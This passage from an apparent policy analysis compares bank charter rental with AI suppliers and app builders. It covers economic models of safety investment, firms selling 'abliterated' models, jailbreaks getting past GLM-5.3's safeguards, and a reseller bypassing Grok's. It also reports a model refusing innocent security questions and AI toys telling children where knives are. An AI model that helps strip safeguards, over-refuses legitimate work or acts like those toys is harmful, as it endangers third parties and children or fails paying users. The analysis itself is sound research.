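Federal regulators have since become more lenient. In 2025, they took the fewest new severe enforcement actions on record against banks of all kinds and ended the most in six years (Dela Cruz and Shahbaz, 2026, *Severe enforcement action terminations reach 6-year high in 2025*). Some banks had fixed their problems or, like Blue Ridge, dropped their partners, but the regulators' priorities had also changed under President Trump. Chambers' *Fintech 2026* notes that they stopped considering a bank's "reputational risk", and that the FDIC's new chairman, Travis Hill, reversed several earlier policies in ways likely to help these partnerships.

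Banks and fintechs jointly asked for looser guidance. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Leading Banking and Fintech Groups Outline Proposed Third-Party Risk Management Reforms* (2026) describes a report released in May by that association, the country's main community-bank lobby and two fintech groups. A bank that rents out its charter earns more when its fintech partners do, so it may want the rules on those partnerships relaxed, unlike New York's hotels, which had good reason to want strict rules for Airbnb.

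On 11 September the regulators proposed replacing the 2023 guidance. Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) explains that the new version would give more weight to a bank's own "reasonable judgment" about risk and drop the special category for partners that support critical activities. Banks could also accept a fintech that has a short history, or that isn't allowed to share some of the information they ask for, if other factors compensated. They would no longer need a full list of their outside partners, though the regulators mean this mainly for office services and other low-risk suppliers. The public can comment until 16 December, according to Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026).

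The bank would still be liable if a partner broke the law while doing regulated banking work for it. This liability is probably the most important part of the old system, and Morrison Foerster doesn't expect banks to examine fintechs any less closely. But liability gives a bank less reason to be careful if it thinks regulators are unlikely to act before something goes badly wrong.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

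A company that supplies an AI model through an API is in a similar position to a partner bank. Many app builders depend on it, and it can cut them off if they break its terms. But it also earns money from them, so it may not want to check closely how they use the model. An app builder can choose the most permissive supplier, as lenders choose banks in states with no interest cap. If a middleman resells access, the supplier may not know who the final customers are, much as Evolve could not identify the people whose money it held.

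A lender that charges 150% interest rents a bank's charter to avoid the rate cap in the borrower's state, which would apply if it lent without a bank. This gives it a strong reason to stay with the bank. But an app builder that rents a closed model usually accepts extra rules from the supplier, so a builder who dislikes those safeguards has a reason to leave.

An AI builder can also leave its supplier much more easily than a financial app can leave its bank. When Blue Ridge dropped its partners, they had to find another insured bank or stop offering accounts, and every insured bank in the country has a federal regulator. A builder that has downloaded an open-weight model can keep using it whatever the supplier later decides. A company that hosts the model for the builder could have a role similar to the bank's, but it needs no charter and can be in another country.

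## What economic models predict about safety when firms share a rented model

An AI supplier and an app builder may each leave safety work to the other, much as Evolve left Synapse to keep many of its records. The supplier can train its model to behave more safely, which helps every app that uses it, and the app builder can add its own filters and checks. Several researchers have built mathematical models of how much safety work each firm will do and how competition affects the result.

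Competition is usually expected to make AI less safe. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, warned that it could push AI companies to release products sooner and spend less on safety research, while a company with few rivals might take more account of the harm its models could do. They also saw a risk in market dominance, because a dominant company has more money to develop powerful models quickly. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review by a large group of experts, noted that firms in very competitive markets tend to underinvest in safety when a product is expensive to develop, cheap to supply and more valuable the more people use it. The experts thought AI fitted that description, but found no direct studies of safety spending in the AI market.

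The formal models don't all support this expectation. Their results differ mainly because they are based on different assumptions about what a company gains by making its product safer.

### An entrant with less reputation to lose

*Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2024) models an incumbent and an entrant that each train their own AI model. Each company decides how much of its training data to label with the most useful answers and how much with the safest ones. The two sometimes conflict, so training for safety makes the model somewhat less useful. A company suffers reputational damage if its model is too unsafe, and the incumbent has a stricter limit because the public and regulators watch large companies more closely. Customers choose whichever model is more useful.

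The main result is that the entrant can compete with much less data than the incumbent, provided the incumbent's dataset is large. Even if the incumbent has infinite data, an entrant with no safety limit needs only a finite amount to match it. Safety training keeps the incumbent's answers some distance from the most useful ones, and more data can't close that gap. This entrant's errors come only from having too little data, so they keep shrinking as it collects more.

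The size of this advantage depends on how much usefulness the incumbent gives up. Jagadeesan and colleagues illustrate their results with an earlier estimate of how fast language models improve with data. At that rate, if the incumbent's loss of usefulness doubles, the entrant needs roughly an eighth as much data. The entrant needs more data if it has a safety limit too, and the amount rises steeply as its limit approaches the incumbent's. Holding both firms to the same safety limit would therefore protect safety but make the incumbent harder to challenge.

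Jagadeesan and colleagues warn of "a race to the bottom for safety". Their model shows only part of such a race, because it fixes both companies' safety limits in advance. The incumbent can lose customers to the entrant, but it can't respond by loosening its own limits.

The economic model also leaves out companies that build on someone else's AI. A startup that rents an AI model needs little training data, so it already avoids the barrier that Jagadeesan and colleagues study. But if it rents through an API, it gets the supplier's safeguards along with the model and can skip only those that other app builders add themselves. The result applies more directly to a new supplier or to a startup that retrains an open-weight model. A startup that retrains a model may not need the better one overall, since it could attract just the customers whose requests the incumbents refuse.

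### How a weak safety rule can backfire

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a supplier and an app builder that work on the same product. In the simplest version, they invest only in safety, and customers pay more for a safer product. The government may set a minimum level of safety for either company or both. The companies agree on how to split the revenue. The supplier then builds the model to some level of safety, and the app builder decides how much to add.

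Suppose each unit of safety brings in revenue of 2, which the companies share equally. Each company's cost is the square of the amount of safety it adds, so the work gets harder as it does more. Their payoffs are:

- Supplier: final safety − (safety the supplier built)²
- App builder: final safety − (safety the app builder added)²

With no floor, the app builder earns 1 for each extra unit of safety. It adds 0.5 whatever the supplier has done, because any further safety would cost more than it earned. The supplier makes the same calculation and also adds 0.5, so the final product has a safety level of 1.0. Each company earns 1.0 − 0.25 = 0.75.

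Suppose the government requires the app builder to reach a safety level of 0.95, which the product already exceeded. If the supplier does nothing, the app builder must provide all 0.95 itself or leave the market. Providing it costs 0.9025, which leaves a payoff of 0.0475, just enough to make staying worthwhile. The supplier gets 0.95 without spending anything, so it stops investing in safety, and the product ends up less safe than it was without the rule.

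Setting a minimum safety level of 0.5 for the supplier as well prevents this. The app builder again finds it worthwhile to add 0.5, and safety returns to 1.0.

| Floors | Supplier builds | Final safety | Supplier's payoff | App builder's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| App builder 0.95 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.0475 |
| App builder 0.95, supplier 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
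| App builder 2, supplier 1 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

With these numbers, any floor between 0.75 and 1 on the app builder alone backfires, and a floor just above 0.75 backfires most. A stricter floor of 1.2 would raise safety to that level, but the outcome would be unfair to the app builder, which would earn nothing. The supplier would build only about 0.1 of the 1.2, enough to keep the app builder from leaving.

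The last row of the table shows that strict floors on both companies can make both better off. They couldn't easily reach this result by private agreement, because once the supplier had built 1.0, the app builder would do better to stop at 1.5 than to go on to 2.0, leaving the supplier with only 0.5. A legal floor makes the app builder's promise to reach 2.0 believable. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why some companies ask for regulation, though an incumbent may also want rules that are hard for a new rival to meet.

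The example fixes each company's share of the revenue at half. In the paper, the companies bargain over the split after they learn the floors, and an app builder left with 0.0475 would surely ask for more. Bargaining doesn't necessarily remove the problem. In the paper's own example, where each unit of safety brings in revenue of 1 and the companies choose the split that maximizes their combined payoff, a floor of 0.49 on the app builder still lowers safety from 0.50 to 0.49. Laufer and colleagues also prove that, for any fixed split that gives both companies something, some weak floor on the app builder lowers safety. The range of harmful floors is smaller when the app builder gets a larger share.

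The paper then simulated almost 50,000 games in which the companies could invest in performance as well as safety. Rules again backfired when they were a little weaker than what the companies would have done anyway and fell mostly on the app builder. In some of the paper's examples, the supplier responded to a rule on the app builder by investing only in performance.

### Why competition can increase safety spending

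*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) adds competition between app builders. One supplier rents its model to several of them, such as travel agencies that use it for customer service chatbots. If a chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency loses money through a fine or damage to its reputation. The supplier doesn't pay for these accidents, but agencies will pay a higher fee for a model that causes fewer of them.

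An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can sell more, partly by taking customers from other agencies. Taking those customers raises its own profit but not the industry's, so each agency usually spends more on safety than would maximise the combined profit of the supplier and all the agencies.

Tsoy's formulas show how large this effect could be. Suppose ten app builders sell fairly similar products (0.5 on a scale from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical), and doubling the amount of safety training halves the cost of the accidents that training can prevent. If the supplier does little of the training, each app gets twice as much of it as would maximise industry profit.

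In this example, however, each app gets a third less safety training when the number of app builders rises from two to ten, because each company sells less and has less to gain from avoiding accidents. The level that would maximise industry profit falls even faster. A fairer comparison also counts what customers gain from the product. By that measure, two app builders do about 13% too little safety training and ten do about 3% too much. This measure still leaves out any accident harm that the companies don't have to pay for.

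The model supplier's safety work improves every app built on its model, so with enough customers it may do nearly all of the safety work. But it gets only part of the benefit back in fees, so it may invest too little. The app builders would be better off if they jointly paid it to do more, but each negotiates its own fee. The supplier invests more when it charges a flat subscription than when it charges by the token, which is the usual pricing for APIs.

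In Tsoy's model, a floor on app builders never reduces safety. Tsoy attributes the difference from Laufer and colleagues' result to their simpler treatment of costs and to their not modelling competition or fee negotiations directly. App builders in the two models also respond differently when the supplier does less. In the worked example above, an unregulated app builder always adds 0.5, so the supplier's cuts make the final product less safe. Only a floor forces the app builder to make up the difference, which lets the supplier stop investing. Tsoy's app builders already have a target and make up any shortfall, so a floor has no effect unless it is above that target, in which case it makes them do more.

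The timing of the negotiation probably matters too. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the companies agree on the revenue split before the supplier decides how much to invest. In Tsoy's model, the supplier invests first and negotiates afterwards, so it can expect a lower fee if it leaves more of the work to the app builders.

It isn't obvious which description better fits real app builders. A large bank with a compliance department may set a maximum error rate for its chatbot and test until the chatbot meets it. A startup with three employees may add the same standard filter to whatever model it rents. If so, weak rules on app builders would be more likely to backfire when the builders are small. Nobody seems to have tested either economic model against data on what companies spend.

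Tsoy's results apply to fairly small errors that companies can reduce with more training data, such as toxic language and unqualified advice, and not to catastrophes. Tsoy also assumes perfect enforcement, which may be unrealistic if AI startups prove as hard to police as sellers of unauthorised vapes. Even with perfect enforcement, an overly strict floor in Tsoy's model may lead app builders to stop using AI or the supplier to leave the market.

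### Safeguards that protect strangers

In the models of Laufer and colleagues and of Tsoy, companies benefit from providing safety, either because customers pay for it or because accidents are expensive. Refusing to write malware doesn't benefit a company in these ways, because the refusal protects strangers and may drive away the paying customer.

Suppose an app has 1,000 customers who each pay $20 a month. A filter against malware costs $300 a month to run and drives away 40 customers, who would have paid $800, so it costs the company $1,100 a month in total. If the filter prevents $10,000 a month of harm to strangers, it is worth having, but the company makes more money without it. Making the company liable for the harm might not change that. If the victims can trace only a tenth of the harm back to the app, the company can expect to pay $1,000 a month, which is still less than the filter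 costs.

Competition now works against safety, because a rival without the filter can win the 40 customers. The app builders in Tsoy's model would have no reason to invest in preventing harm that costs them nothing. Jagadeesan and colleagues' model fits this case better, because its customers care only about usefulness and choose the less restricted AI model if it is more useful.

The backfiring problem, however, mostly disappears. A weak floor backfires by replacing safety work the companies would have done voluntarily. If they would have done none, an enforced floor can only help. The case for requiring the supplier to do its share then depends on which company can provide the safeguard more cheaply or is easier to police.

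The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites sexual images made without the consent of the person shown as another example of harm to third parties. It adds that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm is delayed, hard to trace or spread over many people.

Liability is the usual economic remedy. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies a principle from the economics of accident law: the company that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost should be liable for it. If several companies can each reduce the harm, exempting one of them encourages it to do too little. This reasoning would support making both the supplier and the app builder liable for malware, because the supplier can train the model to refuse and the app builder can see more of what its customers do.

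In an appendix to Tsoy's paper, moving some of the existing liability from app builders to the supplier raises the supplier's fee and changes nothing else. But in that version of the model, the companies negotiate the fee and the app builder's safety work together, which a supplier with thousands of small customers can't easily do. A startup might also go bankrupt before it paid for a large accident, in which case the supplier's liability would matter much more than it does in this model.

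New liability is more likely to increase safety spending if companies can prevent most of the harm. Otherwise it mainly makes the business less profitable, and Tsoy finds that companies may invest less in safety.

### Rival suppliers and open weights

Most of these models don't let an app builder switch to another supplier. Tsoy's main model has only one supplier, but another appendix considers several. There, competition lowers suppliers' fees but leaves safety investment unchanged, as long as switching is difficult enough for suppliers to earn a profit. The app builders still pay for accidents, so they want the same level of safety from any supplier.

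The availability of an open-weight model has a similar effect, because the app builder can use it to bargain for a lower fee. An app builder that switches to open weights has to do all the additional safety work itself. The resulting product is generally less safe, according to Tsoy, because no supplier is making further improvements that all the apps share. This happens even though the app builder has every reason to avoid accidents. If accidents hurt only strangers, it might not do the additional work at all.

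An app builder's experience partly determines how easily it can switch suppliers. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models an app builder that gets better at adapting a supplier's model as people use its app. A rival supplier arrives later. If this experience is worth little, the first supplier charges a high fee while it can and lets the app builder leave. If the experience is worth more, the supplier shares less technical information, because some of it would also help the app builder adapt the rival's model. If the experience is worth a great deal, the supplier cuts its fee to encourage heavy use from the start.

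Government rules that force the supplier to be fully open can also backfire. The supplier may give up on keeping the app builder and raise its fee, which can leave everyone worse off overall. Xu and colleagues also find that a supplier has more trouble keeping an app builder that can apply its experience to another model. So a supplier probably has more freedom to impose an unpopular safeguard when its customers would have to learn a lot to switch.

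*A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) examines why a supplier would release an open model. Without regulation, a supplier with a strong model tends to keep it closed and charge for access, while one with a weaker model may open it partly to attract app builders. This fits the lag between open-weight and closed models. Exempting sufficiently open models from some regulatory costs could lead a supplier to choose openness, but the paper's economic model doesn't measure whether the released AI is safe.

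*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) weighs misuse against the benefits of release. A company that publishes its weights to make a competitor's product less valuable or to set a technical standard may release more than is good for society, because other people suffer the harm from misuse. But a company that earns money from subscriptions may restrict its model more than is good for society, even if the restriction provides no security. A supplier's decision to keep its model closed is therefore weak evidence that closing it makes anyone safer.

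In Xu and colleagues' model, a supplier can compete by changing its fee or its openness, but not its safeguards. A real supplier could also keep an app builder by loosening its usage rules, which might cost it less than cutting its fee. Such imitation is most likely for safeguards that protect third parties, because neither the app builder nor its users would complain about losing them.

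## Startups selling AI models with the safeguards removed

If safeguards that protect strangers don't benefit customers, a startup should be able to attract some customers by removing those safeguards. Abliteration, founded in Palo Alto, California, in 2025, has built its business on this idea. It advertises AI that "doesn't say no", according to *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* (Wright, 2026). On 31 August 2026 it began selling access to a version of GLM-5.3, the top open-weight model for hacking, with many of the usual safeguards removed.

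Abliteration says its version will do security work that other models refuse, including red teaming, in which testers attack a system with its owner's permission to find weak points. But a spokesperson told Wright that the company's models won't write descriptions of child sexual abuse or self-harm and can't produce images or video.

In October, Abliteration added a cheaper product based on a model from DeepSeek (Wright, 2026, *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its 'Unrestricted AI'*). The company pitched it to "product owners and defenders" and promised not to keep customers' prompts or the model's answers. That would reassure a firm testing confidential code, but it would also leave Abliteration with no record of a customer's requests if the customer turned out to be a criminal.

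Abliteration was able to sell its version of GLM-5.3 quickly because Z.ai had already trained the model. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it strengthened its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Abliteration's version was on sale about three days after that delay was due to end.

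Z.ai charges $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens for the original model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Wright's articles don't give Abliteration's prices, funding or number of customers. The prices would be especially useful, because any premium customers pay over Z.ai's rate roughly shows how much they value the missing safeguards and the promise of privacy.

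### Other unrestricted models

Around the start of October, the YouTuber PewDiePie unveiled Ajax, an "uncensored" model that runs on a home computer. He says OpenAI banned him twice while he was making it, according to Downing (2026) in *PewDiePie unveils 'uncensored' Ajax AI model built to run on home PCs*. The bans were for distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, and he finished Ajax despite them. A supplier can clearly cut off a customer who breaks its terms, but OpenAI was stopping him from copying its models, not from releasing a model without safeguards.

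Some companies remove only certain refusals. In July, Multiverse Computing's *GLM 5.1 and Qwen 3.6 27B, Now Uncensored* (2026) announced versions of two Chinese models that answer questions on topics the originals avoided. The company says that avoiding these topics had limited the originals' use in research and journalism, and that its versions still refuse harmful requests. If that is right, a company can remove at least political censorship from a model while keeping its refusals to write malware.

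Other sellers openly want criminals as customers. Todd's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* describes a subscription chatbot that appears in Google's search results, has five price tiers and takes payment in cryptocurrency. Security researchers found that it was reselling access to Grok, the closed model made by Elon Musk's company xAI, after bypassing its safeguards. So a seller of unrestricted AI doesn't always need open weights. But xAI can close this seller's accounts if it can identify them, whereas Z.ai can't take GLM-5.3 back from Abliteration.

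### The case for an unrestricted model

Safeguards also block harmless requests. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June, many customers complained that it refused innocent questions about cybersecurity and biology. The problem is hard to avoid in security work, because a tester checking whether a flaw is dangerous may ask for the same program a thief would.

Models with their safeguards removed have other legitimate uses. WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), a report by the American broadcaster NPR, quotes a terrorism researcher who says police may use an altered model to simulate possible attacks. The head of an AI security company says such models can help catch criminals.

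The developer of a popular tool for removing safeguards makes a more political argument. He told NPR that very few companies now decide what is acceptable to ask, and that if only the powerful can use unrestricted models, they will stay powerful forever. Z.ai makes a milder version of this argument. According to the journalists Baptista and Chen, it said that advanced cyber defence tools should be available to small security teams and open-source developers, not only to those a few closed-model companies choose.

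Wright thinks removing all safeguards is a reckless way to deal with excessive refusals. That criticism is hard to answer when the product is sold to the general public. A security tester needs help with exploits but has no obvious need for a model that will also help a stranger plan a bombing. The argument about power is harder to dismiss, because every alternative requires somebody to decide who can be trusted.

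### How many people use them

In May 2026, Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, listed over 6,000 models altered by one common method, up from about 600 in 2024. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) gives a figure of more than 6,500 for July, but that count also includes models with other labels, so it doesn't show how much the number grew between May and July.

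These counts measure supply better than demand. One altered model may have many users and another none, and several can be versions of the same original. New tools have also made alteration much easier, so the number of models could rise tenfold without a similar rise in users. Nobody can count the requests people make to models on their own computers, so it is difficult to compare use of unrestricted models with use of ChatGPT or Claude, or to say what share of unrestricted models' use falls into categories the leading companies refuse.

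Free altered models are easy to get, which also limits what a company like Abliteration can charge. Its main advantage is probably that it runs the model for its customers, since the largest open-weight models are too big for a home computer. But another company with enough hardware could start from the same weights.

An altered model may also be less capable. Abliteration says that GLM-5.3's reasoning and coding abilities "carry over unchanged". However, *Guardrails Under Test*, a study from the Combating Terrorism Center at the US military academy at West Point, warns that removing refusals from the largest models often makes them perform worse. Tracebit's *Context Bombs Against Abliterated AI Models* describes 82 simulated attacks on a cloud network, in which altered versions of a fairly small model gained administrator access in 2.3% of runs, against 20.5% for the original. Abliteration's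 larger models may be less affected, but customers shouldn't assume that their abilities are unchanged.

### Whether the leading companies lose customers

Suppose a security firm sends Claude 1,000 requests a month and Claude refuses 50. If the firm sends just those 50 to Abliteration, Anthropic loses almost nothing, because Claude wasn't going to answer them. If the refusals annoy the firm so much that it moves all 1,000 requests there, Anthropic loses a customer and has a reason to make Claude refuse less.

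The first outcome seems more likely for most firms. Abliteration advertises that it does work other models refuse, and GLM-5.3 lags behind the best closed models even at hacking, so a firm has good reason to keep using Claude or ChatGPT for everything they will do. It can easily pay for both. Such firms resemble the travellers who stay in a spare room but would never have booked the hotel. But the complaints about Fable 5 came from paying customers, some of whom may have left altogether. To settle the question, we would need to know what Abliteration's customers used before and whether they still use it.

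The leading companies can also keep these customers by relaxing safeguards only for people they have checked. Anthropic did this in April 2026, when it gave selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build sophisticated exploits on its own, through Project Glasswing. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an analysis published by Anthropic, reports that the defenders used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before attackers had anything comparable.

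*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models that are best at writing exploits. OpenAI made its specialised model GPT-5.5-Cyber more permissive in June, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). Abliteration's GLM-5.3 product came out more than two months later, so it can't have prompted the change, though OpenAI may have been responding to other rivals.

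Registration lets a company serve professional testers without offering the same help to everyone else. It could also change who buys from Abliteration. As more testers at large firms get approval elsewhere, its remaining customers will increasingly be people who can't get approval or don't want to identify themselves. Some will be criminals, but others will be the small teams that Z.ai talks about, such as volunteers who maintain free software and have no company to register. The leading companies could weaken the argument for unrestricted models by making it easier for these teams to get access.

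Z.ai, a more permissive supplier, did move towards its stricter rivals by adopting part of this approach. It first gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners and built in systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. But the restriction on access was temporary, and critics told Baptista and Chen that the other safeguards would be harder to enforce after people had downloaded the model.

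### How much harm they do

Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's own safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. The same techniques never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it benefits from this comparison, but CAISI, which tests models for the American government, had similarly found that the safeguards on the previous version, GLM-5.2, allowed it to help develop exploits.

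A skilled attacker gains less from an altered GLM-5.3 than its marketing suggests, because the original will often do the same work after some persuasion. People with little skill or patience probably gain more. Stokel-Walker reports that after Anthropic's researchers removed the model's safeguards, it complied with every harmful request in one set of tests.

The underlying model is capable enough to matter. According to *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026), it produced working exploits for known browser flaws in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic concluded that governments and criminals would probably use models like it to cause real harm.

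The evidence that people misuse altered models is still mostly anecdotal. A user in a chat room for Islamic State supporters claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on a building in the United States, but nobody seems to have checked the claim. On a cybercrime forum, a user who wanted AI to make scam calls got a recommendation for a tool that removes safeguards. Several people on X said they had used altered models to make pornography. People have also used ordinary chatbots with safeguards to plan mass violence.

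Samuel Hunter, a terrorism researcher at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, worries less about the information altered models provide than about their tone. He told NPR that some respond to a plan for a bomb with cheerful encouragement, which could push an isolated person further toward violence.

By 6 October, more than a month after Z.ai released the weights, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3. Blanco reports that Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks this weakens the case for banning open-weight models. The lack of attributed attacks is some evidence against the most alarming predictions, but a month is a short time, and investigators may not find out which model an attacker ran privately.

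Later that month, researchers disclosed two serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that about seven in ten websites use. Abliteration launched its cheaper model within days, while website owners were still rushing to install the fix. Wright thought the timing could hardly have been worse. A permissive model could help owners test their sites that week, but it could also help attackers break in before the owners installed the fix.

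### What hosts and governments have done

Hugging Face forbids models designed to gain unauthorised access, disrupt systems or write malicious code. In early October it took down a version of GLM-5.3 that was named as a tool for offensive hacking. But a month later Stokel-Walker found that the same developer still had another altered version on the site, which users could download after accepting conditions. Other developers were also offering models that they advertised for attacks. Hugging Face didn't answer questions about why it had removed just one.

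Hugging Face's rule is hard to apply because removing a model's refusals doesn't prove that somebody designed it for crime. If Hugging Face judges models mainly by how developers describe them, a developer can comply by changing the description without changing the model. Even a researcher who helped discover how refusals work inside a model told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn".

GitHub, where developers share code, has decided to leave up the tools for removing safeguards. It permits code that people could misuse if the code has "educational value" and benefits security research, according to the law firm Akerman. Security researchers share such code for good reasons, but this policy gives GitHub very few grounds for removing it.

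Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals can alter a model themselves, but he thinks it still matters that Hugging Face makes finished versions available to everyone. New York's success in reducing illegal rentals through the booking sites partly supports him, but an altered model is harder to get rid of because one surviving copy can supply everyone. Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face may make the site more cautious, because a large chipmaker has more to lose from a scandal.

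None of this would stop Abliteration, which already has the weights. The companies that rent it computers or process its payments could probably do more by refusing its business or requiring it to check who its customers are. *Guardrails Under Test* proposes legal duties that would apply to companies that run models for others.

Wright reports that no US federal rule requires AI developers to build in particular safeguards. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called it alarming that American companies were "commercializing access to dangerous capabilities without any regulation". Members of the House of Representatives had watched a demonstration of altered models in April. One of them, Andy Ogles, said he was frightened by how easily people could get this material on "kind of the black market". NPR pointed out, however, that Hugging Face and GitHub are ordinary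 public websites.

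## Companion apps and AI toys built on other companies' models

Unlike Abliteration, a startup that rents a closed model through an API must follow its supplier's terms. Chatbot toys are a good test of how well suppliers enforce those terms, because suppliers such as OpenAI don't let young children use the chatbots they run themselves.

### What suppliers ask of app builders

In early 2024, suppliers made little use of their power to vet, monitor and suspend app builders, according to *Generative AI Should Be Developed and Deployed Responsibly at Every Level*, a report from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning American think tank. The report called the safety measures in suppliers' own chatbots "still minimal" and their requirements for app builders "almost nonexistent".

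The suppliers' own chatbots had an extra filter for abusive content that users couldn't turn off. App builders usually only had to agree to the usage policy and could decide whether to add a filter. Microsoft's version of OpenAI's service was an exception and came with a compulsory filter. People who used an app had almost no way to report it to the supplier, and app builders who were breaking the policy had no reason to report themselves.

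OpenAI had trouble enforcing its ban on chatbots devoted to romantic companionship even in its own GPT Store, where customers publish customised versions of ChatGPT. The store opened in January 2024 with the ban in place, and within two days it contained hundreds of "AI girlfriends".

Model suppliers now have rules about children, but they still give access to almost anyone. In late 2025 the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, asked OpenAI why it let companies put its models in toys. *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI pointed to its usage policy, which tells app builders to "keep minors safe" and not expose them to sexual or violent content. OpenAI also said it monitors its service for violations and offers tools for detecting harmful content. PIRG couldn't establish whether toy companies had to use those tools.

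When PIRG signed up as a developer in March 2026, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card, according to Futurism's *Model Behavior*. Only Anthropic asked what the testers planned to build and whether it was for minors. The testers then built a chatbot imitating an AI teddy bear on three of the platforms, in less than 15 minutes each. NBC News' *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens* describes the gap they found, in which age limits apply to people who use a chatbot but often not to developers who build on the same model. PIRG counted more than two dozen toys whose sellers advertised them as running on leading models.

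OpenAI and Anthropic can vet customers when they think the risk is high enough, as their registration rules for hacking models show. A question on a form would at least make an honest toy company think about the rules. A company could lie, but a false answer would give the supplier an easy reason to close the account.

### How OpenAI cut off a teddy bear

PIRG bought four AI toys in 2025 and was able to test three fully. The worst was Kumma, a $99 stuffed bear from Singapore-based FoloToy. It ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o unless the owner picked a different model on a settings page.

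The toy bear Kumma told the testers where to find knives and how to light a match. Combs (2025) reports that it also talked about sex in conversations longer than ten minutes, and that it raised sexual topics the testers hadn't mentioned. The toys answered the same question differently on different occasions, so the tests show what the bear could say to a child but not how often it would.

Within days of PIRG's 13 November report, OpenAI suspended FoloToy for violating its policies, according to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025). FoloToy stopped selling its AI toys and carried out a safety audit. By December its Kumma bear was on sale again. *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* reports that the bear no longer explained matches or sexual kinks, and that OpenAI hadn't disclosed the terms of the suspension.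 When PIRG retested Kumma for its 2026 report, the bear cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones.

FoloToy fixed its product, but we can't tell how much OpenAI had to do with it, because the suspension coincided with a lot of bad publicity. FoloToy already offered its customers other models, so it could probably have kept selling the bear without OpenAI's. OpenAI acted only after PIRG had published its findings, although it was supposedly monitoring the traffic. No federal examiner checked how well OpenAI supervised its customers, as one would for a bank that rents out its charter.

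### Toys that still fail

Two of the seven toys PIRG tested in 2026 gave sexually explicit answers, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). One was the $120 GoLabs AI Panda, which also listed ten places to look for knives in the house. The other was the Alilo Smart AI Bunny, which Alilo markets for children as young as three. The bunny had also failed PIRG's tests the year before, when Alilo promised a "rigorous and detailed review" and OpenAI said it was looking into the company. Both toys' filters became less reliable as a conversation went on, so a short test by a parent or a shop could easily miss the problem.

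Parents often can't find out which company's model a toy uses. Curio, which makes a talking rocket, mentions OpenAI and Perplexity only in the fine print, as companies that may receive a child's data. A parent who doesn't know the supplier can't complain to it, and the supplier may not learn about the toy until a group like PIRG investigates it.

The problem goes well beyond a couple of brands. In January 2026, the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media found that more than a quarter of the AI toy responses it tested were unsuitable for children, according to *Child advocacy groups urge major retailers to stop AI toy sales* (Carley, 2026). In *UK Government, Amazon and eBay Investigate AI Chatbot Toy Bunny*, Mortimer (2026) found at least 28 chatbot toys on sale in Britain with no evidence of safety testing.

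Amazon, Walmart and Macy's removed the toys PIRG had flagged, according to Belsky (2026), in *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations*. A few days later, more than 155 child safety groups and experts wrote to Amazon and eBay asking them to suspend sales of all chatbot toys for under-16s until independent tests showed the toys were safe. They had counted more than 50 on Amazon's American site. Many listings promoted the toy for children as young as three but gave an age setting of 16 to 18. Amazon replied that it requires outside sellers to obey the law, but this offers little protection where no law sets a standard for what a toy may say.

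The largest toy companies had been slower to sell AI toys. Mattel announced a partnership with OpenAI in 2025 but then delayed its first AI toy, Combs reports. It had earlier withdrawn Hello Barbie, a talking doll that could only speak prewritten lines, after complaints about hacking and privacy. A company with Mattel's reputation has much more to lose from one obscene conversation than a small firm selling through Amazon. Jagadeesan and colleagues assume roughly the same about incumbents in their model.

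In September 2026, California banned the manufacture and sale of toys that contain a companion chatbot, and the ban lasts until 1 January 2031, according to CalMatters' *SB 867* (2026). It applies to both Mattel and FoloToy. *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor’s Desk*, from the office of Senator Steve Padilla, describes it as a four-year pause on such toys for children under 16.

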